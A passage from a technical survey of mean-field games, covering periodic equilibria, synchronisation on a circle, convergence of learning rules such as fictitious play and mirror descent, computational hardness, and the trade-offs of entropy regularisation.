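The spirals end because players discount the future. If each point in a region of the (z, m) plane moves according to the equations, the area of the region grows at rate ρ. A periodic equilibrium would be a closed curve, and the region inside it would keep the same area forever, which is impossible if ρ > 0.

If players minimise their long-run average cost instead, ρ is 0 and the argument no longer applies. For κ above κ_c, the growth rates are then purely imaginary, and Höfer and Soner find infinitely many periodic equilibria around the even split. Small cycles have a period of about 2π/√(κ − κ_c). This is 2π when κ = 1 and η = 0, which explains why Bayraktar and Zhang's finite-horizon game gains equilibria whenever the horizon grows by π, half a cycle. Höfer and Soner also cite a result that each of these periodic flows gives an approximate Nash equilibrium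 of the N-player game, in which a player can gain at most C/√N by deviating.

In these cycles the population never settles, although every player has perfect foresight and responds optimally. *Climb on the Bandwagon* (2018) reports similar behaviour among conformists who maximise lifetime utility. It studies both the case where moving is equally easy at all times and the case where reaching the majority becomes harder as society becomes more polarised. For some parameters the population reaches a consensus, and for others it oscillates forever.

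An equilibrium can therefore be stable in one sense but not the other. Suppose players in the two-state game prefer the minority, with κ = −2κ_c. The response to constant forecasts then has slope −2, so players who repeatedly revise such a forecast overshoot the even split by more each time. But the equation for λ has a negative root, so an equilibrium flow that starts near the even split converges to it. Players who foresee the whole flow know that the imbalance will shrink, so they respond less than they would to a permanent one.

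### Synchronisation on a circle

The two-state game is a simplified version of a game based on the Kuramoto model, a standard model of how oscillators such as flashing fireflies synchronize. In *Synchronization in a Kuramoto Mean Field Game* (Carmona, Cormier and Soner, 2022), each player chooses the speed at which their position on a circle changes, subject to noise of size σ. Speed u costs u²/2, and being at x costs κ times the average of 1 − cos(x − y) over the other players' positions y. Players discount at rate ρ. If the population is spread evenly around the circle, every position costs the same, so every player chooses zero speed and the noise keeps the population evenly spread. This incoherent state is a stationary equilibrium for every κ.

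The critical strength is now κ_c = ρσ² + σ⁴/2. Carmona and colleagues prove that above κ_c there are also stationary equilibria in which players cluster, and that the clusters shrink to a point as κ goes to infinity. They also prove that below κ_c, from any start close enough to the incoherent state, there is an equilibrium flow that converges to that state exponentially fast. Their proof that all equilibrium flows converge to it requires κ < ρσ²/4. With ρ = 1/2 and σ = 1, κ_c is 1, but this proof covers only κ < 0.125.

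Höfer closes the gap, with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as time passes. The players' chosen velocity −∂V/∂x and the spreading effect of noise together give the mass of the population a net velocity

−∂V/∂x − (σ²/2) ∂(log m)/∂x.

Let Q be the population's average of the square of this velocity, which is zero when the distribution stands still. Let Φ be the planner's potential plus two terms that measure how concentrated the density is and how steeply it varies. Höfer shows that in discounted potential games

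d/dt (Φ − Q/2) = −ρQ.

Φ − Q/2 is bounded from below, so it can't fall forever at a fixed rate, and the integral of Q over all time must be finite. As a result, the distribution changes less and less over successive time windows of fixed length, which rules out periodic equilibria. Without discounting (ρ = 0), the formula makes Φ − Q/2 constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, and nothing forces the motion to die down.

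To cover the whole range below κ_c, Höfer also has to show that the incoherent state is the only stationary equilibrium there. A stationary equilibrium is a stationary point of Φ, so letting the distribution diffuse slightly must not change Φ to first order. Diffusion reduces the two extra terms in Φ and increases the misalignment between players. For κ < κ_c, the reduction exceeds the increase unless the distribution is already uniform, so no other stationary equilibrium exists. Every equilibrium flow therefore converges to the incoherent state.

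Above κ_c the long-run behaviour is less clear. Rotating a clustered equilibrium round the circle gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Höfer's theorem doesn't rule out a flow that drifts among them ever more slowly. In Carmona and colleagues' simulation with ρ = 1/2, σ = 1 and κ = 2, a population that started in two clusters quickly merged into one and approached a stationary equilibrium. The initial distribution determined where on the circle the final cluster formed.

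Carmona and colleagues conjectured that the clustered equilibria for a given κ are all rotations of one another. *Stationary equilibria and their stability in a Kuramoto MFG with strong interaction* (2023) proves this for large κ when players minimise their long-run average cost, and shows that some finite-horizon equilibria approach the clustered state. *Uniqueness of synchronized stationary equilibria in the Kuramoto mean field game* (2026) also studies uniqueness, and treats these equilibria as the game's possible organised long-run states.

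### Players who only look at the present

According to Neumann, stationary equilibria are worth studying because they are the main interest in economic applications, they are easier to compute, and one can often show that time-varying equilibria or learning procedures converge to them. The periodic equilibria above do not converge to a stationary one, but they require players to foresee the whole flow of distributions. *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games* (2020) assumes much less foresight. At every moment, players observe the current distribution and choose a strategy that would be optimal if it never changed. The distribution then changes as players follow these strategies, and the process repeats.

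In the two-state game, this means that z satisfies (ρ + 2η) z + z|z|/2 = κm at every moment, while m follows the same equation as before. Near the even split,

m′ ≈ 2η (κ/κ_c − 1) m,

so the even split loses its stability at the same critical value as under perfect foresight. But the state of the system is now the single number m, which can't oscillate. For κ above κ_c, any initial majority grows or shrinks steadily until it reaches the size it has in the stationary equilibrium on its side. The spirals and cycles disappear, so in this game they are a product of foresight.

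Overshooting also disappears. When players prefer the minority and κ = −2κ_c, the imbalance shrinks at rate 6η instead of alternating and growing. In best-response iteration the whole population replaces its behaviour at once, but here players can change states only at a limited rate and revise their choices as the imbalance shrinks.

In games with finitely many actions, exact best responses still jump from one action to another, so when actions tie, the population may be able to move in several directions. Neumann proves that, under fairly general conditions, the myopic process converges to a stationary equilibrium with a deterministic strategy if it starts close enough to it. Convergence from every starting point needs stronger assumptions. The local result doesn't cover equilibria in which players must randomise, such as the even split in the congestion game.

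## Which learning rules converge, and to which equilibrium?

Repeated best response overshoots under congestion because the whole population replaces its behaviour in every round. Most learning rules for mean-field games therefore make players adjust more slowly. This can prevent overshooting, but it doesn't help at the even split of a herding game, where best responses push players away from the equilibrium however slowly they adjust.

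### Damped iteration

Let R(ν) be the flow that results when everybody responds to the forecast ν, using a rule that gives exactly one response, such as the logit response. Damped iteration moves the forecast only a fraction α of the way towards that flow:

νₖ₊₁ = (1 − α) νₖ + α R(νₖ).

With α = 1 this is ordinary iteration. The forecast error G(ν) = ν − R(ν) is zero exactly at a fixed point, and the update is the same as νₖ₊₁ = νₖ − α G(νₖ). Guo and Laurière prove that it converges if there are constants m > 0 and L such that, for any two flows,

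(G(ν) − G(ν′)) · (ν − ν′) ≥ m |ν − ν′|² and |G(ν) − G(ν′)| ≤ L |ν − ν′|.

The dot multiplies the two differences entry by entry and adds up the products, and |·| is Euclidean length.

To see why, write d for the difference between two forecasts and g for the difference between their errors. One round turns d into d − αg, and

|d − αg|² = |d|² − 2α g·d + α²|g|² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²L²) |d|².

The factor is below 1 when 0 < α < 2m/L². If α is also at most 1, so that the forecast stays a mixture of flows, the update is a contraction, and its iterates converge to the unique fixed point by Banach's theorem.

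When the forecast is a single number, the first condition requires the slope of R to be at most 1 − m. It does not limit how steeply R may fall, since a small enough α compensates for any finite slope. This is a uniform version of the first condition that Graber and Mészáros use to prove uniqueness.

In the two-option game with β = 4, a = 0 and temperature 1, the slope of the logit response under congestion lies between −2 and 0. The slope of G is then between 1 and 3, so the theorem covers every α below 2/9. A direct calculation shows convergence for every α below 2/3, because the slope of the damped update lies between 1 − 3α and 1 − α and so stays strictly between −1 and 1. With α = 1/3, players who start from a forecast of 0.1 move to 0.39, 0.495 and then 0.500. Without damping, they end up alternating between 0.02 and 0.98.

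Under herding, the response has slope 2 at p = 1/2, so the damped update has slope 1 − α + 2α = 1 + α. This exceeds 1 for every positive α, so no update rate stabilises the even split. Damping only slows the population's move from there to 0.02 or 0.98.

The theorem doesn't cover exact best responses, because R then jumps. In the congestion game, exact best responses raise the share p by α(1 − p) when p is below 1/2 and lower it by αp when p is above 1/2. The share soon enters the band between (1 − α)/2 and (1 + α)/2 and keeps crossing 1/2. With α = 0.1, the band runs from 0.45 to 0.55. A smaller α narrows the band but slows the approach to it, which suggests reducing α as learning proceeds.

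### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, players respond to the average of all past flows. If ν̄ₖ is the average after k rounds and dₖ₊₁ is the flow of a best response to it, then

ν̄ₖ₊₁ = k/(k + 1) ν̄ₖ + 1/(k + 1) dₖ₊₁,

which is damped iteration with α = 1/(k + 1).

Suppose that everybody in the congestion game first picks option 1, and that indifferent players pick option 1. The responses then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, while their averages, which are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, converge to 1/2. After an odd number of rounds k, the average is 1/2 + 1/(2k) and its exploitability is about β/(2k). The exploitability of the latest response is still β, the largest possible value.

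To use the result, one has to turn the average flow back into a policy, as the section on existence explained. Guo and Laurière warn that this policy may not reproduce the average flow exactly, because the average mixes flows from different policies. The policy does reproduce it if the transitions don't depend on the population, since an average of possible flows is then also a possible flow.

There are two classes of games in which one can show that the exploitability of the average goes to zero. One is potential games with such transitions. In these games a fictitious planner has a cost Ψ(ν) that falls at the rate rₜ(s, a, νₜ) when a little mass is added to state s and action a at date t. Moving the average ν̄ₖ towards a best response lowers Ψ at a rate equal to what the best response earns over the average, and this is the exploitability Eₖ. Since the step has size 1/(k + 1),

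Ψ(ν̄ₖ₊₁) ≤ Ψ(ν̄ₖ) − Eₖ/(k + 1) + C/(k + 1)²,

where the last term allows for the curvature of Ψ. The terms C/(k + 1)² have a finite sum and Ψ can't fall forever, so the sum of Eₖ/(k + 1) is finite too. But the sum of 1/(k + 1) is infinite, so Eₖ can't stay above any positive number. Nor can it keep rebounding. It changes by at most a constant over k per round, so each climb from ε/2 back to ε takes a number of rounds proportional to k and adds a fixed amount to a sum that is finite. Hence Eₖ goes to zero. Guo and Laurière point out that fictitious play here is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm of 1956, which minimises a function by repeatedly minimising its linear approximation.

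The other class is games that satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity, for which Perrin and colleagues proved convergence in 2020 with a continuous-time version of fictitious play. The average now moves at rate (d − ν̄)/t, where d is the best response to it, and its exploitability is E = r(ν̄) · (d − ν̄). Because d is optimal, small changes in d have no first-order effect on E. Therefore

dE/dt = t (dr/dt) · (dν̄/dt) − E/t.

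Monotonicity makes the first term zero or negative, because rewards fall on average where the population grows. So E falls at least as fast as 1/t, the same rate as in the congestion example. Outside these classes, fictitious play has no general guarantee of convergence.

### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent only evaluates the current policy in each round, whereas fictitious play solves a complete decision problem. Let Qₜ(s, a) be a player's expected reward from taking action a in state s at date t and then following the current policy, when everyone else follows it too. In each round, players add α Qₜ(s, a) to a running total yₜ(s, a), then choose action a with probability proportional to exp(yₜ(s, a)). This rule is a softmax of the totals, and with two actions it is the logit response to them at temperature 1.

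In the two-option game, the log-odds of option 1 rise in each round by α times its current advantage. Under congestion with a = 0, each round multiplies a small deviation of the log-odds from zero by 1 − αβ/2, so the share choosing option 1 settles at 1/2 if α is less than 4/β. Under herding the factor is 1 + αβ/2, so the population moves away from the even split.

The running totals also change where learning settles. With β = 4 and a baseline advantage of a = 2, the equilibrium share is 3/4. Damped logit iteration at temperature 1 settles at about 0.66 instead, because the options are equally good at 3/4 and the logit response there would be 1/2. Online mirror descent settles at 3/4 because it keeps adjusting until the two options in use are equally good.

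Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent*, prove convergence for a continuous-time version. They follow the divergence H between an equilibrium policy π* and the current policy π. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) for two distributions p and q, averaged over the states that the equilibrium population visits. With ν* = Flow(π*), it changes at the rate

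dH/dt = J(π; ν*) − J(π*; ν*) + S,

where S is the Lasry–Lions sum for the two flows. The difference between the first two terms is never positive, because π* is optimal against ν*, and monotonicity ensures that S isn't positive either. In the congestion game with a = 0 the total is −2β(p − 1/2)².

If S is negative whenever the two flows differ, the policies converge to the set of equilibria. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Perolat and colleagues doubt that a general one exists. It also doesn't automatically apply to discrete rounds, where the step size has to be small enough, as the limit 4/β shows.

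Online mirror descent needs about half as much memory as fictitious play. In the largest game that Perolat and colleagues tested, which has 273 billion states and includes common noise, mirror descent used 5 terabytes and fictitious play used 10. They also report that mirror descent converged significantly faster.

Without strict monotonicity, the population may not converge. In rock-paper-scissors, where a player meets a random opponent and gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, S is zero. The only equilibrium gives each option a third of the population, but dH/dt is also zero, so in continuous time the population circles the equilibrium forever at a constant divergence from it. In discrete rounds it spirals outwards, because H is a convex function of the running totals, and a step that doesn't change a convex function to first order can only raise it. The average in continuous-time fictitious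 play still converges, because the argument for 1/t also holds when the sum is zero.

### Making the last policy converge

Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, look for a learning rule whose latest policy converges. They explain that averaging policies may mean little in large games, where a neural network represents the policy, because the policy isn't a linear function of the network's parameters.

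In this rule, the players start each round from the previous round's policy σₖ. They then play σₖ₊₁, the only equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's reward is reduced by λ times the divergence between their policy and σₖ. A variant of mirror descent approaches σₖ₊₁ exponentially fast. With a small enough step η, each step multiplies the remaining divergence between the current policy and σₖ₊₁ by at most 1 − λη/2.

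Isobe and colleagues show that the divergence from any equilibrium of the original game falls in every round by at least the divergence between σₖ₊₁ and σₖ. This divergence can't fall below zero, so the policies change less and less and the penalty fades, unlike a fixed entropy bonus. They prove that the policies converge to the set of equilibria, even if there are many. The proof requires weak monotonicity (the Lasry–Lions sum may be zero), Lipschitz rewards, transitions that don't depend on the population, and a starting policy that gives every action a positive probability. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate.

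Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, obtain a speed under similar assumptions. Their rule changes the flow directly, without going through policies. It takes a step in the direction of the rewards, adds a pull back towards the starting flow d₀, and then moves to the nearest flow that the transition probabilities allow:

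dₖ₊₁ = nearest feasible flow to (1 − bₖ) dₖ + bₖ d₀ + αₖ r(dₖ).

The pull bₖ shrinks like 1/k and the step αₖ like 1/√k. Without the pull, a step in rock-paper-scissors would move at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium and so end further from it.

After k rounds, the remaining violation of the equilibrium condition is at most a constant divided by √k. Aydın and colleagues construct a small game in which it shrinks no faster than this. Each round requires solving a quadratic programme, which takes polynomial time but more computation than applying a softmax.

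They also show that in a weakly monotone game, where the equilibrium flows form a convex set, the rule converges to the equilibrium flow nearest to d₀. This is a property of the algorithm and is little evidence of how players would behave, since they would have no reason to measure distances to an arbitrary starting flow.

### When there is no monotonicity

In games with several separate equilibria, the starting forecast usually determines which one a rule converges to. In the herding game, for example, repeated best response, fictitious play and online mirror descent all lead everybody to the option that starts with the majority.

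More can be said about potential games because fictitious play lowers the planner's cost in them, apart from small errors. Briani and Cardaliaguet (2016) call an equilibrium stable if the equations linearised around it have only the zero solution. A stable equilibrium is isolated from all others with the same initial distribution. *Stable solutions in potential mean field game systems* proves that if a flow minimises the planner's cost from some starting time, its continuation from any later time is stable and is the only minimiser from there. For example, in the alignment game with T = 1 and an even start, the equilibria with final means of 0.618 and −0.618 tie for the lowest cost, but once the population has moved towards one of them, only that one is optimal.

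Fictitious play can move away from an equilibrium that is stable in Briani and Cardaliaguet's sense, however close it starts. Their statement that it converges to any stable equilibrium from a close enough start is therefore too broad. In the same alignment game, the even split is stable in their sense because the response there has slope 2, so the linearised condition x = 2x has only the solution 0. But round k + 1 of fictitious play multiplies a small deviation by about 1 + 1/(k + 1), so the deviation grows in proportion to the number of rounds until the population has left the even split. Their proof picks a round after which responses stay close to the average and then requires a close enough start, but that round depends on the start.

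The conclusion does hold for a minimiser that is isolated in their sense. To leave its neighbourhood, fictitious play would have to raise the planner's cost by a fixed amount, and after enough rounds the remaining errors C/k² sum to less than that amount.

Fictitious play can converge to an equilibrium that is only a local minimum of the planner's cost. If 55% of the players start in state 1 and T = 1, the equilibrium with final mean −0.53 is one example. Fictitious play converges to it from forecasts below about −0.11, as does undamped iteration. A learning rule can therefore settle on an equilibrium that vanishing common noise and large finite games both rule out.

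The alignment game is also submodular, so a forecast with more players in state 1 never leads to fewer players there. In such games even undamped iteration converges if it starts at an extreme. Suppose that players first expect everybody to end up in state −1. The response can't be lower than this forecast, and each later response can't be lower than the one before, so the flows rise to a limit. If the response is continuous, the limit is an equilibrium. No equilibrium lies below the initial forecast, so by monotonicity none lies below any later flow, and the limit is the smallest equilibrium. Starting at the other extreme gives the largest.

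With 55% of the players in state 1 and T = 1, the forecast −1 leads to final means that begin −0.73, −0.63, −0.59 and converge to −0.53. The forecast 1 leads to final means that begin 0.78, 0.71 and converge to 0.68. This method can't find the equilibrium in between, at −0.11, but it can test for uniqueness, because if the two limits coincide there is only one equilibrium. *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* (2026) proves a similar result for games in which players choose when to stop, with a learning sequence that never decreases and converges to the smallest solution.

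### Some games are hard for every rule

There may be no learning rule that finds an equilibrium quickly in every game. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) proved in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when rewards and transitions satisfy only a Lipschitz condition, according to Isobe and colleagues and Aydın and colleagues.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find, as with the fixed points that Kakutani's theorem guarantees. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. The result is therefore strong evidence, though not proof, that no learning rule is fast in every case.

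The hardness result concerns the worst game in a class, and many individual games are easy to solve. It explains why every guarantee above relies on some structure, such as a well-behaved response, a potential or monotonicity. Aydın and colleagues' rule is consistent with it because the rule requires monotone rewards and transitions that don't depend on the population.

### Searching for equilibria by optimisation

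Guo and Laurière describe a method that needs none of this structure, called mean-field occupation measure optimisation (MF-OMO). It treats three sets of numbers as unknowns: the flow ν, a value vₜ(s) for every date and state, and a loss zₜ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every date, state and action. The flow is an equilibrium flow if one can find values and losses such that

- ν starts from μ₀ and moves according to the transition probabilities that it itself produces;
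- vₜ(s) = rₜ(s, a, νₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) vₜ₊₁(s′) + zₜ(s, a), with v equal to zero after the last date;
- Σ zₜ(s, a) νₜ(s, a) = 0.

The second condition makes vₜ(s) at least as large as what any action can earn, and z is each action's shortfall. Under the third, players use only actions with no shortfall. MF-OMO minimises the squared errors in the first two conditions plus the left-hand side of the third. This total is never negative and is zero exactly at the equilibria.

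If the first two conditions hold and v is the optimal value, the total is the exploitability. In the herding game with a = 0, the curve of exploitability against p peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. Descending this curve from any p between those peaks leads to the even split, p = 1/2. Fictitious play and mirror descent move away from the even split when started in the same range, unless they start exactly at 1/2.

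Guo and Laurière prove a convergence result for projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small downhill step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. The result assumes that the rewards and transitions are smooth functions of a common type, such as those built from polynomials and exponentials. If the method starts close enough to an equilibrium, with suitable initial values for v and z, the flow stays near that equilibrium and its exploitability goes to zero. If the equilibrium flow is isolated, the method converges to it. So different starting points can, in principle, recover every isolated equilibrium.

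The guarantee is only local. The function usually isn't convex, so from a distant start the method can get stuck at a point where the function is positive. An exhaustive search is possible if the rewards are linear in the population and the transitions don't depend on it. At equilibrium, either the share of players or the loss must be zero for every combination of date, state and action. Each way of choosing which is zero gives a linear programme, and solving them all finds every equilibrium. The number of programmes can double with each additional action or date, so this is practical only for small games.

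### What happens in experiments

Guo and Laurière compare learning rules on a crowd in a concert room, modeled as a 15 by 15 grid. The players make 20 moves and want to be near two points on the bottom wall. They dislike moving, and their reward also includes −c times the logarithm of their cell's population share. This game is monotone, since a cell becomes less attractive as it fills and the crowd doesn't affect how players move. In some runs, a random extra displacement follows half of the moves. A second game with c = 1 uses a 7 by 7 maze and 10 moves. Each rule ran for 1,000 rounds, and the table lists the rule with the lowest exploitability.

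| Game | c | Random moves | Best rule | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert room | 1 | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.0077 |
| Concert room | 1 | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| Concert room | 10 | no | fictitious play with softmax responses | 0.53 |
| Concert room | 10 | yes | fictitious play | 0.17 |
| Maze | 1 | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Maze | 1 | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.000095 |

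In the concert room, undamped iteration oscillated at high exploitability when c = 1, even with softmax responses. Damped iteration with α = 0.01 and exact best responses improved slowly. It kept improving with random moves but began to oscillate without them. Boltzmann policy iteration, which applies a softmax to the latest action values without accumulating them, also remained far from equilibrium.

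Mirror descent with step 0.1 did best at c = 1 but failed at c = 10. With step 0.01 it reached 0.66 without random moves and 0.48 with them. This fits the two-option calculation, where the largest workable step is 4/β, so congestion ten times as strong requires a step a tenth as large. This limit on step size does not appear in the continuous-time convergence theorem.

In the epidemic game, a player's risk of infection depends on the share of ill players, so the convergence proofs for monotone games don't apply. Guo and Laurière tested several algorithms on this game with horizons of 50 and 100 dates, giving each roughly equal computing time. They compared mirror descent, fictitious play and a method by Cui and Koeppl with MF-OMO, run with three kinds of gradient descent. With 50 dates, only MF-OMO with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, reduced exploitability to below 1%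 of its initial value. With 100 dates, all three versions of MF-OMO reached that level, but none of the other methods did. These results cover one set of parameters and one uniform starting point.

The mean-field approximation can greatly reduce computing time. On a small road network, 20 rounds of mirror descent on the mean-field game took about 0.076 seconds, while 20 rounds of a standard algorithm on the corresponding 50-driver game took about 120 seconds. These timings don't show how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy.

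The search described earlier for several equilibria in the game where animals choose among five sites also used MF-OMO. In 235 of the 240 runs, the method reduced exploitability to a thousandth of its initial value within 400 steps, so it almost always found an approximate equilibrium, though often not the one it had started near.

This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which may require starting closer to an equilibrium. The theorem also covers plain gradient descent, but the experiment used a variant with momentum. The runs were classified only by which of the three best sites' equilibria they ended nearest. Gathering at one of the two worse sites is an equilibrium too, so some of these runs may have reached equilibria that weren't counted separately.

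## What does entropy regularisation repair, and at what cost?

Damped iteration needs a response that changes gradually with the forecast, but in a finite game the exact best response jumps from one action to another. Entropy regularisation removes the jumps by changing the players' objective so that it penalises concentrating on a few actions. The optimal policy then becomes a logit response, which varies smoothly with the forecast. But the regularised game is slightly different, and its equilibria differ from those of the original.

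### The regularised problem

Take a temperature τ > 0 and a prior policy q that gives every action a positive probability, such as the uniform policy. Cui and Koeppl subtract

τ log( πₜ(a | s) / qₜ(a | s) )

from the reward at each date. On average, a player in state s therefore pays τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their policy from the prior. If the prior is uniform, this amounts to adding τ times the entropy −Σ π log π, apart from a constant.

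Consider a single decision first, where action a is worth Q(a). The player chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / q(a) ).

Let π*(a) = q(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). Inserting this definition turns the objective into

τ log Z − τ × (divergence of π from π*).

The divergence is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy and τ log Z is its value. With a uniform prior, π* is the logit response.

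With several dates, the agent works backwards as before, except that this smooth value replaces the maximum:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a, νₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′),
Vₜ(s) = τ log Σ qₜ(a | s) exp( Qₜ(s, a)/τ ).

This is the soft Bellman recursion. With a uniform prior, Vₜ(s) is at most τ log |A| below the value of the best action. The gap is largest in states where one action is good and all the others are bad, so regularised players avoid such states more than unregularised players do.

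A regularised equilibrium is a policy that is optimal in this sense against its own flow. Since every flow now has exactly one best response, which varies continuously with the flow, existence follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the version of Kakutani's theorem for ordinary functions.

Cui and Koeppl also study a shortcut, the Boltzmann equilibrium, in which players apply the logit formula to the ordinary action values, which are computed with the exact maximum. In one-shot games this coincides with the entropy-regularised equilibrium. In longer games, Boltzmann players randomise at every date but plan as if they would choose optimally from the next date on.

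### Convergence at high temperatures, accuracy at low ones

Cui and Koeppl prove one theorem about high temperatures and one about low temperatures. Both assume that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the mean-field term. Suppose that a change of size δ in the flow changes every action value by at most K_Q δ, and that a change of size δ in the policy changes the flow by at most K_Flow δ. Repeated regularised best response is then a contraction if

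τ > ½ |A| (|A| − 1) K_Q K_Flow (q_max / q_min)²,

where q_max and q_min are the largest and smallest probabilities in the prior. For the version with the soft recursion, τ must also stay above some fixed positive number on which K_Q depends. The formula works because the logit response depends on the action values only through Q/τ, so a high enough temperature offsets any finite sensitivity to the forecast.

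*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper estimate. If no action value changes by more than δ, the sum of the absolute changes in the logit probabilities is at most δ/τ, however many actions there are. A prior q only adds the constant τ log q(a) to each action value, so it doesn't affect this bound. Using the estimate in Cui and Koeppl's argument lowers the threshold to K_Q K_Flow, when distances between distributions are also measured by sums of absolute differences.

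The second theorem applies to any sequence of regularised equilibria whose temperatures fall to zero. For every ε > 0, the policies far enough along the sequence are ε-Nash equilibria of the original N-player game if N is large enough.

A short argument also gives a rate. Let π be a regularised equilibrium policy with a uniform prior, and let π′ be any other policy. Against the equilibrium flow, π is at least as good as π′ once both have paid their penalties. So π′ can earn more reward than π only by as much as its penalty is larger, and no penalty exceeds τ log |A| per date. With dates 0 to T, the exploitability of π is therefore at most

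τ (T + 1) log |A|.

The first theorem requires a temperature above a threshold that depends on the game, but the second guarantees accuracy only as the temperature falls. Long horizons worsen this conflict because small changes accumulate over time and raise K_Q and K_Flow. *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2021) proves a similar contraction for games whose transitions don't depend on the population. Akbaş and colleagues note that the regularisation it requires grows with the horizon.

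### The trade-off in the congestion game

Let β = 4 and a = 1 in the congestion version of the two-option game. Option 1 has an advantage of 5 − 8p at share p, so the exact equilibrium is p = 0.625. With a uniform prior, a regularised equilibrium satisfies

τ log( p/(1 − p) ) = 5 − 8p.

The slope of the logit response is never steeper than −β/(2τ), which is −2/τ in this game, so iteration is a contraction for every τ above 2. The theorem's threshold, K_Q K_Flow, is also 2 here. This threshold is almost exact, since by the slope test from the section on repeated best response, the equilibrium becomes unstable once τ falls below about 1.97.

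| Temperature | Equilibrium share | Exploitability | Steepest slope | Update rates α that ensure convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.555 | 0.25 | −0.8 | all up to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.08 | −4 | below 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.622 | 0.009 | −40 | below 0.049 |
| 0 (exact) | 0.625 | 0 | jump | no fixed rate |

At temperature 2.5, plain iteration converges, but to a share closer to an even split than to the exact equilibrium. At 0.5, the equilibrium is much more accurate, but plain iteration ends up jumping between about 0.002 and 1.00. Damping with an update rate of 0.2 stops the jumping, and players who start from a forecast of 0.5 move to 0.576, 0.598 and then 0.600.

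In this game, the iteration can converge even when the temperature is too low to ensure this by itself, provided the updates are damped. Lowering the temperature reduces both the exploitability and the permitted update rate roughly in proportion, so convergence is slower. Damping doesn't help at the even split of a herding game.

Unless the problems in PPAD are easy, some games have no temperature that is low enough for accuracy and still lets iteration converge quickly. If every game had one, approximate equilibria would be easy to compute, contrary to the hardness result in the previous section.

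### Moving the prior

The regularised equilibrium is biased because the penalty pulls players' policies towards the prior. If the prior were already an equilibrium policy, there would be no bias. Cui and Koeppl therefore propose prior descent, which computes a regularised equilibrium, makes its policy the new prior, and repeats.

In the two-option game, each round of prior descent adds (the advantage of option 1)/τ to the log-odds of option 1, with the advantage measured at the new share. The shares can stop moving only where the advantage is zero or everybody picks the same option. With β = 4, a = 1 and a fixed temperature of 2.5, the results are:

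| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing option 1 | 0.555 | 0.586 | 0.603 | 0.613 |
| Exploitability | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Each round multiplies the distance from 0.625 by about 0.57. The inner iteration remains a contraction because the temperature never falls, and the bias still disappears.

Each round has the same form as in Isobe and colleagues' rule, whose convergence proof needs weak monotonicity. For other games, Cui and Koeppl offer a safeguard but no convergence proof. A very high temperature keeps the new policy almost the same as the prior, so some temperature always makes the policy at most slightly worse. But there may be no temperature that makes it better.

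In their threshold formula, the required temperature grows with q_max/q_min, and so rises as the prior concentrates on a few actions, which also seems to be a problem for prior descent. The sharper estimate from Akbaş and colleagues shows that this growth comes from the method of proof. A temperature above K_Q K_Flow is enough for every prior, although it may be far higher than one would like to use.

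### Cui and Koeppl's experiments

Cui and Koeppl tested regularisation on four games, starting from a uniform prior. The simplest was the left/right game, where the penalty for a given share of players is twice as large on the right as on the left. In equilibrium, two thirds of the players go left. The theorem ensures convergence for temperatures above 1, and they observed it from about 0.7. The slope test gives a threshold of 0.73. At that temperature, 58% go left and the exploitability is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the uniform policy.

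In the epidemic game, neither exact best-response iteration nor fictitious play converged, but Boltzmann iteration did at a temperature of 0.07. The resulting behaviour makes sense. Players keep their distance while many are ill, then hold the ill share near the level at which they are indifferent about distancing, and stop distancing shortly before the game ends. At lower temperatures Boltzmann iteration converges more slowly, and when the temperature is low enough it cycles instead.

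In the epidemic game, the lowest average exploitability with a uniform prior was about 0.281, a little more than half the cost of keeping away for one date. Prior descent reduced it to about 0.068, but to achieve this Cui and Koeppl had to raise the temperature by a constant factor after each change of prior. With a fixed temperature that worked for the uniform prior, exploitability did not always fall from one round to the next. In the left/right game and in rock-paper-scissors, prior descent reached the exact equilibrium with a fixed temperature.

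Regularisation failed in the taxi game. Most states require one specific action, such as a turn towards the passenger's destination, so the uniform policy is extremely bad, with an exploitability of about 35. A high temperature keeps players close to that policy, but the taxis kept switching between districts at the lower temperatures tested. Cui and Koeppl expected prior descent to help but didn't run it because every round requires many runs of deep reinforcement learning.

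They also point out that, at temperatures where iteration doesn't converge, it can still pass through policies with lower exploitability. This is hard to use in practice because one doesn't know in advance when to stop, and exploitability estimates are noisy in large games.

### Uniqueness in the herding game

At a high enough temperature, every game covered by the theorem has a unique regularised equilibrium, even if it has several exact ones. Under herding with a = 0, write m = 2p − 1 for the imbalance between the options. A regularised equilibrium with a uniform prior satisfies

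m = tanh( βm / (2τ) ).

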